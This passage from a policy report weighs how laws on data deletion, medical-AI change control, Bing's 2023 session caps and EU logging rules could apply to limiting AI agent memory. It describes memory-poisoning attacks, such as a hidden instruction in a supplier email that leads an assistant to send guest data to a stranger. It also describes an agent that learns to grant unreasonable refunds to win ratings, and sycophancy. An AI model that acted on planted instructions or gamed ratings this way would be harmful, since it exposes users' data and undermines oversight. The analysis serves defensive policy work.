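The second row is the lesson learned by Shao and colleagues' customer service agent, and the third is a stored goal of the kind that worries Bengio and colleagues. Nobody could ask for either to be erased, because neither is about a person. The AEPD expressly leaves out agents that process no personal data, and gives the example of a group of agents that looks for anomalies in stock market data. If one of those agents stored a bad rule and acted on it for a year, it could do a lot of financial damage without raising a question under the GDPR.

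It isn't always obvious whether a note is personal data, because the phrase "any information relating to" a person is broad. "Quick refunds get good reviews" becomes personal data if the note adds that Tom wrote the review. A planted request to trust a certain company, like those Microsoft found, might count as personal data if it were stored as a preference in a user's profile. It probably wouldn't count in a company's shared memory, though the danger is much the same.

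A company can also comply with privacy law without making its agent any safer. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a company may remove identifying details and keep the rest indefinitely. For example, if the merged severance range in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests no longer identified anyone, the company could have kept it, and the agent would have been just as likely to make its mistaken promise.

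Consent creates a different gap, because the person who could object to the memory is the one who wanted it. Nadia may be happy for the assistant to remember that it can pay small invoices. The note is accurate, and she agreed to its purpose. She can withdraw her consent at any time, and the GDPR requires this to be as easy as giving it, but she has no reason to do so until a forged invoice arrives. Sycophancy is similar. A user who enjoys being agreed with will gladly let a chatbot remember their opinions, and Pulipaka and colleagues' tests suggest that this may make its answers worse.

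Privacy law sometimes conflicts with safety. The guest's nut allergy is among the most sensitive kinds of data under the GDPR, so a cautious company might configure its assistant never to store it. A better design would store the allergy with the event, show it to the assistant whenever it plans the menu, and delete it after the event. The GDPR allows this if the company has a valid exception for health data, such as the guest's explicit consent, but a company that only wanted to avoid fines might find it simpler not to store the allergy at all.

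The GDPR's principles would be useful in a safety law if they applied to everything an agent stores. Purpose limitation could stop an agent that learned a shortcut in a test environment from using it on a live payment system, whether or not the shortcut mentions a person. Storage limitation could make a permission expire when the job it was for is finished. The right to erasure would be less useful, because it relies on people recognising that a record is about them. A bad rule for granting refunds isn't about anyone, so nobody would ask for its erasure, and the company running the agent would have to look for such rules itself.

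## What happened when laws made organisations forget?

Laws have limited how organisations can use a person's past since at least 1970, when the US Congress told credit bureaus to stop reporting old debts. Economists have since measured the effects of removing information from lenders and search engines, and regulators have examined how thoroughly companies delete it. American lenders and European search engines seem to have suffered little harm. But in Chile, a mass deletion of default records reduced borrowing among people who had no defaults on record. Nearly all of these laws also left the information available somewhere. That may be enough to protect the person it describes, but not to limit the memory of an agent that can search for it.

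### Old debts in American credit files

Credit bureaus collect records of people's loans and repayments and sell reports on them to lenders. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* bars bureaus from reporting bankruptcies more than ten years old and most other unfavourable information more than seven years old. They can report criminal convictions of any age. The rule covers only reports, so a bureau can keep old records in its files. New York's twelve-hour rule for chatbots similarly restricts use but not storage.

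Selling a debt does not restart the seven years. Suppose a borrower stops paying a credit card on 1 March 2020, and the bank later passes the debt to a collection agency. The seven years start 180 days after the missed payment, on 28 August 2020, so bureaus must stop reporting the debt after 28 August 2027. That date stays the same if the agency sells the debt to another agency in 2024. A law on agent memory would need a similar rule so that the time limit doesn't restart whenever the software rewrites a summary.

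The time limits don't apply to reports for a loan or life insurance policy of $150,000 or more, or for a job that pays $75,000 or more. Congress last raised these amounts in 1996, and inflation has widened the exemptions since. A fixed threshold in an agent law, such as a number of stored tokens, would probably go out of date much faster.

The Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* summarises research on what happens to car loans when a bankruptcy drops off a person's credit report. Their credit score rises by 17 points, the interest rate on new loans falls by about 0.23 percentage points, and borrowing rises by $18. Removing the records transfers about $19 million a year to people who were once bankrupt and costs society about $598,000, or three cents for every dollar transferred.

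Some people get more credit than they can manage after a bankruptcy is removed from their credit report. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* calls the initial boost to their creditworthiness spurious. Their scores and card limits jump then, but they later have lower scores and miss more payments than their original scores would have predicted. The law works by letting lenders think these borrowers are slightly more creditworthy than they are, and Congress accepts this to give people a second chance.

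The effects of removing information depend on whether anyone was using it. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* also finds a large increase in credit limits after a bankruptcy disappears from a person's record, but no effect on employment or earnings. The record helped to predict how people would handle credit, but not how they would do at work.

Medical debts are an even clearer case. In 2023, the three national credit bureaus deleted unpaid medical bills of less than $500 from their reports. Duarte, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports*, compared people whose debts had been just above and just below that amount. The deletion cut the number of medical debts on a person's report by 61%, but the researchers found no evidence over the next two years that it helped people borrow or repay. Their models for predicting who would default performed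 almost identically with and without information on medical debts.

A regulator could run the same kind of check before limiting an agent's memory by removing one category of stored information and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. If it doesn't, deleting that category would do little harm but wouldn't make anyone safer.

### Chile's mass deletion

Chile removed far more information at once in 2012, when a new law forced credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of the country's adults. Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson, Luis Opazo and Seth Zimmerman studied the results in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*.

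Lenders who can't see past defaults have to treat otherwise similar applicants alike. In a hypothetical group of 100 people with the same income and a short borrowing history, 20 have defaulted before. A lender expects 30% of those 20 to default again, compared with 5% of the other 80, so it can offer the two groups different terms if it has the records. If it can't tell them apart, it expects 10 defaults among the 100 and has to treat everyone as a 10% risk. That is much better for the 20, but it doubles the apparent risk of the other 80.

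Liberman and his co-authors found in Chilean bank data that people who looked safer to lenders after the deletion borrowed 11.8% more, while people who looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5% because the second group had done most of the borrowing. Apparent risk rose most for poorer people with no defaults and little borrowing history, who had few other ways to show that they were reliable. Zimmerman said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that policies restricting information often "hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

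Something similar happened in the United States in 2017, when credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from their reports. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people who lost a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Their card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where the records had been common.

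The cost in Chile was probably higher than the three cents on the dollar for American bankruptcies because Chile deleted recent defaults along with old ones, for millions of people on the same day. The American limit removes each bankruptcy once it is old and less informative about the person. If agents are similar, letting old notes expire one by one should do less damage than wiping the whole memory every few months.

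An agent that forgets what it learned about individuals also has to judge them by the average for their group. Suppose Nadia's assistant, from the catering example, has learned that one of her 30 suppliers sends inflated invoices. If it has to delete that note, it can either trust all 30 or check every invoice. Checking them all is safer, but the 29 honest suppliers wait longer to be paid.

### Shorter search logs in Europe

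Search engines log what people search for, along with details that can link the searches to a particular computer. In 2006, the internet company AOL released the searches of 658,000 users with numbers in place of their names. Reporters used the searches user 4417749 had made over time to identify her as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia.

European data protection authorities wanted companies to keep less of this history. Their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, recommended a maximum of six months in its *Opinion on data protection issues related to search engines* (2008). The Article 29 Working Party (2009) repeated that figure the following February, when it met Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Ixquick, a smaller search engine. Yahoo had already cut its retention period from 13 months to three in December 2008, and Microsoft cut Bing's from 18 months to six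 in January 2010.

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, used these changes to test whether search results got worse. They couldn't measure accuracy directly, so they looked at where people in the UK went after using a search engine. If a person left Bing for another search page, the first results had probably been disappointing. For Bing, they estimated:

visits_ijt = β₀ + β₁(Post_t × Bing_j) + δ_j + α_i + ρ_t + ε_ijt

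The left side is the percentage of people leaving search engine j in week t who went to search site i. Post is 1 after Bing's change and 0 before it. The terms δ, α and ρ account for lasting differences between search engines, between sites and between weeks, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β₁ measures how much Bing changed compared with Yahoo and Google over the same period. A positive β₁ would mean people repeated more searches after Bing shortened its logs.

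Chiou and Tucker estimated β₁ at −0.05 percentage points for Bing and −0.01 for Yahoo, neither distinguishable from zero. The Bing result is more informative because its margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 0.03 points. Yahoo's margin allows an increase of up to about 0.22 points, a quarter of the 0.85% of outgoing clicks that the average search site in the sample received. Yahoo's shorter logs could therefore have done some harm that the test was too imprecise to detect.

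Google was also an imperfect comparison for Yahoo. Chiou and Tucker treat its policy as unchanged, but EDRi's *Google reduces search data retention time to 9 months, but not enough* (2008) reports that Google announced a cut from 18 months to nine that September, three months before Yahoo's. This doesn't affect the Bing result in the same way, because Bing's change came more than a year later.

The policies mostly aimed to anonymise old logs by removing details such as IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. A search engine could still use the logs to find that people who typed a certain phrase usually clicked the third result, even if it could no longer identify those people. The study is therefore better evidence about forgetting who did something than about forgetting what they did. An AI agent could similarly keep a general method for fixing a fault after losing the name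 of the customer who reported it, but it couldn't use a customer's preferences without knowing whose they were.

More data does help with unusual searches. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied only how much data it could use. Its results improved when it had more data on rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic they studied. They didn't test the age of the data, but age and amount are related. If a query comes up once a year, a six-month log will usually contain no earlier example. A retention limit on an agent would likewise harm rare tasks most, such as an annual tax return, and hardly affect daily ones.

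Nobody outside the companies could easily check the logs, and the Working Party could only advise. In April 2011, Yahoo raised its limit from three months to 18. It argued that it needed more data on users' behaviour to personalise shopping recommendations and news, and to keep up with competitors. *Yahoo! Data Retention*, by the American digital rights group CDT, called the reversal a "race to the bottom for privacy". Chiou and Tucker found no improvement in search accuracy after the increase, but they did not measure personalisation, Yahoo's stated reason for the change. AI companies offer memory for much the same reason, so the study can't show that they would lose nothing by limiting it.

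### Google Spain and the right to be forgotten

In 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction to recover debts owed by Mario Costeja González. More than a decade later, the notices still came up when people searched for his name on Google. He complained to Spain's data protection authority, which refused to make the newspaper take them down but told Google to stop linking to them. Google appealed, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it.

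The court decided that a search engine is responsible for the personal data in its results. People can ask it to remove links from searches for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, out of date or excessive. The search engine can refuse when the public has a strong enough interest in the information, for instance because the person is a politician. If it refuses, the person can go to a data protection authority or to court.

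Google only had to stop listing the notices when someone searched for Costeja González's name. The newspaper kept them, and a search for other words could still find them. The change did help him, since a prospective client would most likely search for his name.

In about the first five years of the new right, people asked Google to remove links to 3.2 million web addresses, and Google removed slightly under half. It had to weigh privacy against the public interest each time, so a private company made most of the decisions. An agent's developer would have a similar role under a law that banned "dangerous" memories without defining them.

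Anyone can easily check a delisting by searching for their own name, but it is harder to tell whether an organisation has erased a record from its internal systems. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handled erasure during 2025. Nearly two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average.

Half of the authorities raised concerns about back-ups, which were among the most common problems. Many organisations had no procedure for erasing a person's data from back-ups, and some waited for a new back-up to overwrite the old one. If a company restores its systems from an old copy after a cyberattack, a record it has erased can come back. The EDPB therefore wants organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again after restoring a back-up. Similarly, a company that rolled back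 an agent's memory after a poisoning attack would need to keep track of which notes had expired and delete them again.

Some organisations let customers close an account or delete an app and treated this as erasure, but kept the data in their own systems. Others treated poor anonymisation as erasure, when they had only hidden part of the data or replaced a name with a code. One organisation assumed that the right to erasure didn't cover personal data in emails, which would be a serious mistake for a company whose agent reads email.

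Retention periods also caused trouble because different laws required different periods for different records. One organisation responded by applying the longest period to everything. Agent developers might do the same if a law set separate limits for preferences, permissions and summaries. Another organisation set a better example. When the retention period ends, its software gathers all of a person's data from every system, moves it where employees can't reach it, and erases it a month later.

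These findings probably make organisations look better than they are. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations but received only 764 responses, and in many countries answering was voluntary. Organisations that had been ignoring erasure requests had good reason to ignore the questionnaire too. Most of those that answered had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so their procedures were largely untested.

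The penalties in the report are also modest. The Dutch authority fined a company €6,000 for ignoring requests, and the Finnish authority fined a parking company €75,000 for failings that included keeping data it no longer needed. A court later reduced the Finnish fine to €70,000. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million, or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, but this maximum does little to deter a company that doesn't expect anyone to check.

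### Deletion as a penalty

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used deletion to punish companies that collected or kept data improperly. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a case over Alexa, its voice assistant. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and sometimes kept written transcripts even after such a request. Amazon denied breaking the law.

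According to the FTC, children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children. The settlement required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and barred it from improving its products with data that parents had asked it to delete. The transcripts are a warning for anyone writing a law on agent memory, because a company can comply with a request to delete a recording and still have every word of it in text.

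In other cases the FTC has gone further and made companies destroy what they built from the data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used some customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about this and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. In 2021, the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with customers' pictures. The next year, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete data it had collected from children through a diet app, along with any algorithms derived from that data.

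These orders are harsh because they require a company to delete the whole model, however much or little each photo contributed to it. Unlearning might one day offer a more precise remedy, but destroying a model deprives the company of what it gained by breaking the rules, which could deter others. It is hard to know how well this works, because the FTC relied partly on a sworn statement from Everalbum that it had carried out the deletion, and there are no before-and-after studies like those on credit. The company said it had already released a new facial recognition model that used none of the photos, so the order may not have set it back much.

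A law on agents could likewise require a company to delete the summaries and learned rules that an agent derived from unlawfully kept notes. This should be easier than destroying a trained model, if the software recorded which notes each summary came from.

### Expiry dates for information

All of these laws deal with particular records. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who studies internet governance at Oxford, proposed something much broader in his book *Delete* (2009). He argues that for most of history people forgot by default, because remembering took effort. Now that digital storage is cheap, keeping everything takes less effort than deciding what to delete. One of his examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist whom American border guards turned away in 2006 after finding an online article in which he mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s.

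Mayer-Schönberger suggests giving information an expiry date. Whenever people saved a file, they would choose a date for the computer to delete it. People who shared a record could agree on its date, and the law could limit how long some kinds of information are kept. He doesn't expect this to stop anyone determined to keep a copy. The main benefit would be to make people think about how long the information would be useful.

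Snapchat built a popular app on a similar idea, with messages that disappeared after a few seconds. The FTC charged it with misleading users, because recipients had several easy ways to save the messages, and Snapchat settled in 2014.

Expiry dates suit some things agents store, such as the date of Tom's tasting. But an agent may write dozens of notes a day without showing them to anyone, so its user would never have the moment of reflection that Mayer-Schönberger considers important. The agent could choose the dates itself, but it would choose worst for the most dangerous notes. An agent that has learned "quick refunds get good reviews" has no reason to expect the lesson to stop being true next month.

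### Protecting a person or restraining a system

The people a privacy law protects often help check that organisations comply, because they usually know what should have been forgotten and want it gone.

| What had to go | Who had to remove it | Who could check | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old debts in American credit reports | Credit bureaus | The borrower, by reading the report | The bureau's own files |
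| Default records in Chile | Credit bureaus | Borrowers and lenders | Lenders' guesses from other information |
| Identifying details in search logs | Search engines | Hardly anyone outside the company | The searches |
| Links to pages about a person | Google | The person, by searching | The pages themselves |
| Children's recordings | Amazon | The FTC | Recordings from accounts still in use |
| Facial recognition models | Everalbum | The FTC, partly through a sworn statement | A newer model |

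Agent memory is most like the search logs, because it often has no such inspector. Users tend to want the notes kept, and the other people at risk don't know what the agent has stored. A safety limit enforced only in response to complaints would therefore miss much of what it was meant to prevent.

The copies that remain are also more of a problem when agents can search them. Costeja González benefited because most people won't search through old newspapers to learn about someone's debts. An agent might search the whole archive in seconds if the information seemed useful for its task. If a law makes an agent delete a note about Tom's surgery but leaves Tom's email in the inbox, the agent can read the email and write the note again. Making information harder to find is often enough to protect a person from other people, but a limit on agents has to cover what they can reach as well as what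 they have saved.

Privacy and credit laws also accept worse decisions in exchange for fairness. A lender who can't see a ten-year-old bankruptcy will sometimes lend to the wrong person, and society may reasonably think that giving people a fresh start justifies the occasional bad loan. An agent has no comparable claim to a fresh start. If it once deleted a customer's database by mistake, a record of the error could help it avoid doing so again, and a law that erased the record would make it less safe. A memory limit meant for safety is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the agent's behaviour, and none of the precedents was a test of whether forgetting does that.

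## What happened when AI systems were frozen or their sessions cut short?

Two closer precedents restricted AI systems directly. For years, American regulators cleared medical AI on the assumption that it would stay the same after it went on sale. They loosened this restriction slowly, and most manufacturers have not used the extra freedom. In February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five turns, then raised the limit to 20 within six weeks. Both cases help show how such limits hold up when companies and users push against them, but neither is good evidence on whether the restriction made the AI safer.

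### Medical software that had to stay the same

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software that helps diagnose or treat disease, before companies can sell them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. A manufacturer that needs to change it later generally has to file a new submission.

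AI software fitted this system as long as it was "locked". The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, an April 2019 discussion paper, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. A locked program for reading mammograms would interpret an image the same way on its first day in a hospital as it would two years later. The AI software the FDA had cleared by then was typically locked.

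This definition concerns behaviour, so fixing an agent's weights would not be enough to make it locked. Nadia's catering assistant might order salmon for 40 people in May and, given the same request in June, order for 30 because it saved a note about leftovers. Deleting its memory would bring it closer to being locked, but most language models generate text partly at random and can still answer the same question differently. A law that copied the definition word for word would exclude nearly every agent on the market.

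The FDA proposed a new regulatory path because some algorithms keep learning after release. They might adjust to a hospital's local patients or to a doctor's preferences, much as an agent's memory adjusts to its user. Under the existing rules, the manufacturer would have needed a new review whenever this learning significantly affected the device's performance. Freezing software can make it less safe. For example, if a hospital buys scanners that produce slightly different images, a locked program may become less accurate.

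### Agreeing changes in advance

The FDA's solution was the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new submission. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) recommends that each plan contain a list of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol has to specify the results a new version must achieve. A plan can cover changes that people make manually and changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning.

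In the 2019 paper's example, a manufacturer that sells software for managing healing scars from skin images can't use a plan to turn it into software for diagnosing melanoma, where a mistake would be far more serious. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also says that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning" and doesn't let a manufacturer replace the model without restriction.

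Congress also dealt with the risk that many small changes could add up. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. An agent that keeps rewriting its own summaries can drift in the same way, and a regulator could require the maker to keep comparing the agent with the version the maker first tested.

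Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how its developers updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised along with the original device. They retrained the model and tested it on patients whose data they hadn't used in training. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly rules out). They also had to confirm that it was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. Fibresolve is still a locked device, because its model changes only when the developers release an update.

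The FDA was slow to set up this system. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, but Congress did not explicitly authorise them until December 2022. The FDA finished its guidance for AI devices in December 2024, more than five years after the earlier discussion paper. Other countries may follow, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

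Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. Of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), which summarises *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), but the two counts cover different sets of devices.

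Dabek and colleagues describe the low uptake as a possible missed opportunity and think manufacturers face barriers that nobody has identified yet. Many manufacturers may also be content to sell a product that stays the same. The market has grown without widespread use of plans. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 977 authorisations from January 2023 to June 2026, about 279 a year, up from 135 a year between 2020 and 2022. But about three quarters of all authorised AI devices are in radiology, and remembering earlier patients would add little to a program that looks for a fracture in one scan. People value an assistant partly because it remembers them, so its maker would have more reason to resist a freeze.

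### When a device changes without an update

Generative AI makes it harder to decide what counts as a change. In another discussion paper, released on 18 August 2026, the FDA notes that generative devices can evolve through changes to their models, prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). A device can also change when the supplier of its underlying model releases an update. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that performance may drift without any distinct modification that would trigger a new check. Memory could change an agent in this way, since manufacturers will not file paperwork each time an agent saves a note.

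One option in the paper is to repeat a device's tests at intervals after release, whether or not its manufacturer has announced a change. This would suit agents with memory better than reviewing each change, because the tests would pick up the combined effect of thousands of notes. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz is sceptical, having found the FDA reluctant to make that trade before. The paper is only a request for comments, which were due by 19 October, and doesn't change any policy.

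### Learning after release under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a similar mechanism. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, has to put it through an assessment before release and again after any substantial modification. Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn after release doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. The biggest difference from the American system is that the AI Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems carry out their own assessments, whereas the FDA reviews each plan itself.

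Article 15 also requires the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. This duty is especially relevant to memory. Shao and colleagues' customer service agent fell into this kind of feedback loop when a high rating for one unreasonable refund led it to grant more. The same kind of loop occurs when an agent reads its own mistaken summaries.

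The Act doesn't settle whether an agent with fixed weights "continues to learn" when it saves notes. Its preamble describes adaptiveness as a self-learning capability that allows a system to change while in use, which could include saving notes. Even if it does, these rules would cover few personal assistants. A system sold to screen job applicants is high-risk, but one that reschedules menu tastings almost certainly isn't.

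### Five turns with Bing

Microsoft's problem with Bing arose within single conversations. Researchers and journalists had got the chatbot, then in an early preview, to become "emotional", reveal internal information or get confused, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and a reply.

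Microsoft first capped Bing chats at five turns because, according to its *The new Bing & Edge*, very long chats "can confuse the underlying chat model". At the limit, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the user cleared the old conversation by clicking a broom icon. Search Engine Journal reported that Bing could become repetitive or unhelpful in sessions of 15 or more questions, well above the first cap.

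Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The five-turn cap affected more than that 1%. If a question and its reply count as two messages, the cap ended conversations after ten messages, including those that would have run to 12 or 40.

The cap drew a backlash on social media. Within days, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day and promised to bring back longer chats (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). The daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023), and the session limit had reached eight turns by 4 March (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*, 2023). On 8 March, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi announced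 limits of ten turns per session and 120 per day (Digital Trends, 2023). By 31 March, the limits were 20 turns per session and 200 per day (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*, 2023).

By the end of March the cap was 20 turns, so users could again go past the 15 questions at which Bing had started to go wrong. Either Microsoft had improved the chatbot enough to make longer sessions acceptable, or it was tolerating more risk. Mehdi credited "steady progress with quality of experience", which may well be true, but Microsoft was also under pressure from users. It gave no failure rates for sessions of five, ten or 20 turns in its announcements, so outsiders could not judge which reason mattered more.

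### Session caps and memory limits

A session cap limits how much can build up in the context window during one conversation, while a retention limit applies to what remains afterwards. An agent could obey a five-turn cap and still read six months of notes at the start of every session, and an agent that keeps nothing between sessions could still go wrong in the fortieth turn of a conversation.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues' OpenClaw experiment left open whether text that accumulates within one session can make an AI less safe. The Bing episode suggests that it can. However, the evidence is a handful of incidents with a chatbot from early 2023, and some of the problems, such as repetition, were more annoying than dangerous.

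Counting turns also suits chatbots better than agents. Somebody who asks an agent to book a holiday has used one turn, but the agent might visit 60 websites and fill its context window several times before it replies. Zittrain's limit on steps would account for this work. But by shortening sessions, either kind of cap could encourage developers to make agents write more to persistent memory, because an agent does better on a long task if it saves its progress before a session ends. A law that capped sessions without limiting memory might therefore move the problem from long sessions to persistent memory.

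### Who decides when to loosen a limit

The FDA's freeze lasted longer mainly because a manufacturer needed permission to sell a device it had significantly changed. Microsoft didn't need permission to change Bing's limits. That helped at first, because it could restrict Bing soon after the incidents, whereas a new law would have taken months at best. But it could also loosen the cap without showing anyone that longer conversations had become safe.

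The law explains only part of the contrast. Bing's chatbot was in a preview, when users expect frequent changes, and a wrong diagnosis usually matters more than a rude reply. The FDA also chose to loosen its own rule, and it authorised the first plans before Congress had said it could. The medical case is distinctive because each manufacturer had to accept a test in exchange for more freedom.

The same exchange could work for limits on AI agents. Under a change control plan, Microsoft could still have imposed the five-turn cap overnight, but it would have had to say in advance what would justify raising the cap. For example, it might have allowed ten turns once testers found hostile or confused replies in fewer than one in 1,000 ten-turn conversations. A company that wanted to extend an agent's memory from 30 days to 90 could have to show that the agent passed the same safety tests with 90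 days of notes. If agent developers were as slow to use such plans as device manufacturers have been, the stricter limit would stay in place.

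## Can an agent forget while its overseers keep the records?

A law could make an agent lose access to old information while people keep a copy. It could limit how long information stays where the agent can read it, and require people to keep an activity log the agent can't reach. Without the log, deleting an agent's memory could also delete the evidence of why it did something harmful. But the log would contain a lot of private information, and disputes over ChatGPT conversations and European phone records suggest it would be hard to protect.

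### Investigating a harmful email

Suppose Nadia's catering assistant deletes each of its notes after 90 days. On 2 March, it reads an email that appears to come from a fish supplier. The email contains a hidden instruction to remember that this supplier needs a copy of every guest list, and the assistant saves a note. On 20 May, while planning a wedding, the assistant emails the "supplier" a list of 80 guests, including their allergies and one guest's pregnancy. The assistant deletes the note on 31 May. On 15 June, the pregnant guest complains that a stranger knows about her pregnancy.

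Nadia can find the email in her sent folder, but nothing in the assistant's memory explains it. If she asks the assistant why it sent the list, it can only guess. An attacker may have planted the instruction, or the assistant may have misapplied a genuine request from another supplier. It might also have sent the list without any memory at all, in which case deleting notes wouldn't prevent a repeat. To find out, investigators would need several records:

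| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| What did the assistant do? | The email, its attachment and the time of each tool call |
| What had it read? | Everything in its context window when it wrote the email, including the note |
| Where did the note come from? | The entry for 2 March, with a link to the supplier's email |
| Could anything have stopped it? | The results of any safety filters, and Nadia's approvals |
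| Would it happen again? | The model version, the settings and a copy of the memory as it stood on 20 May |

Investigators could use that last set of records to run the same request many times with and without the note. If the assistant sent the list only when it had the note, the note was probably the cause.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and the code around the model, so that investigators can tell which one contributed to the harm. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that an agent may be exposed to manipulated text only briefly. The paper therefore calls for saving a full copy of any memory the agent can write to, since a version number is enough only for memory the agent can't change. It also calls for saving the text a model generates while reasoning, but describes collecting and storing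 all this efficiently as an open research problem.

Loomba and Leong point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026) that a company could also have legal obligations both to delete and to retain an assistant's saved memory.

### Existing duties to keep logs

The EU has a logging rule for high-risk AI systems, though it doesn't apply yet. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and monitor it in use. Under Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Organisations that use the system have the same minimum, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*.

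These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Under a grace period described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, systems already on the market are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Saving notes changes an agent's behaviour but arguably not its design, so an agent released in November 2027 might accumulate memory for years without having to keep these logs.

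Nadia's assistant almost certainly isn't high-risk. Even for agents that are, *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes, the rule doesn't specify what to record about tool calls, memory writes or work that one agent hands to another. Legislators were more precise about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs for those systems must include when each use started and ended, which database the system checked, the data that produced a match and who verified the result. A similar list for agents could include every change to memory and its source.

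*Beyond Predictable Paths* also warns that six months may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly. If Nadia's guest complained in October, a six-month log would still contain the email of 20 May, but the record of how the note entered memory could have been deleted on 2 September. A law could avoid this by starting the six-month period when the agent loses the note. The agent lost it on 31 May, so the record of its origin would last until 30 November.

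Some industries keep records for much longer. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokerages to keep communications about their business for at least three years. They must store electronic records in a form that nobody can alter or erase, or keep an audit trail that can recreate the original. If a brokerage's agent emails a client, a law that made the firm delete every copy after 90 days would conflict with this rule. The law could avoid the conflict by removing the email only from the agent's memory and leaving the firm's archive alone.

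The brokerage rule also leaves a gap, because it preserves the message to the client but not necessarily the note that led the agent to send it. An archive also misses messages sent through channels it doesn't cover. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the Commission $125 million because employees had discussed business on WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm hadn't kept the messages. An agent that leaves notes for other agents in a shared folder could create the same problem.

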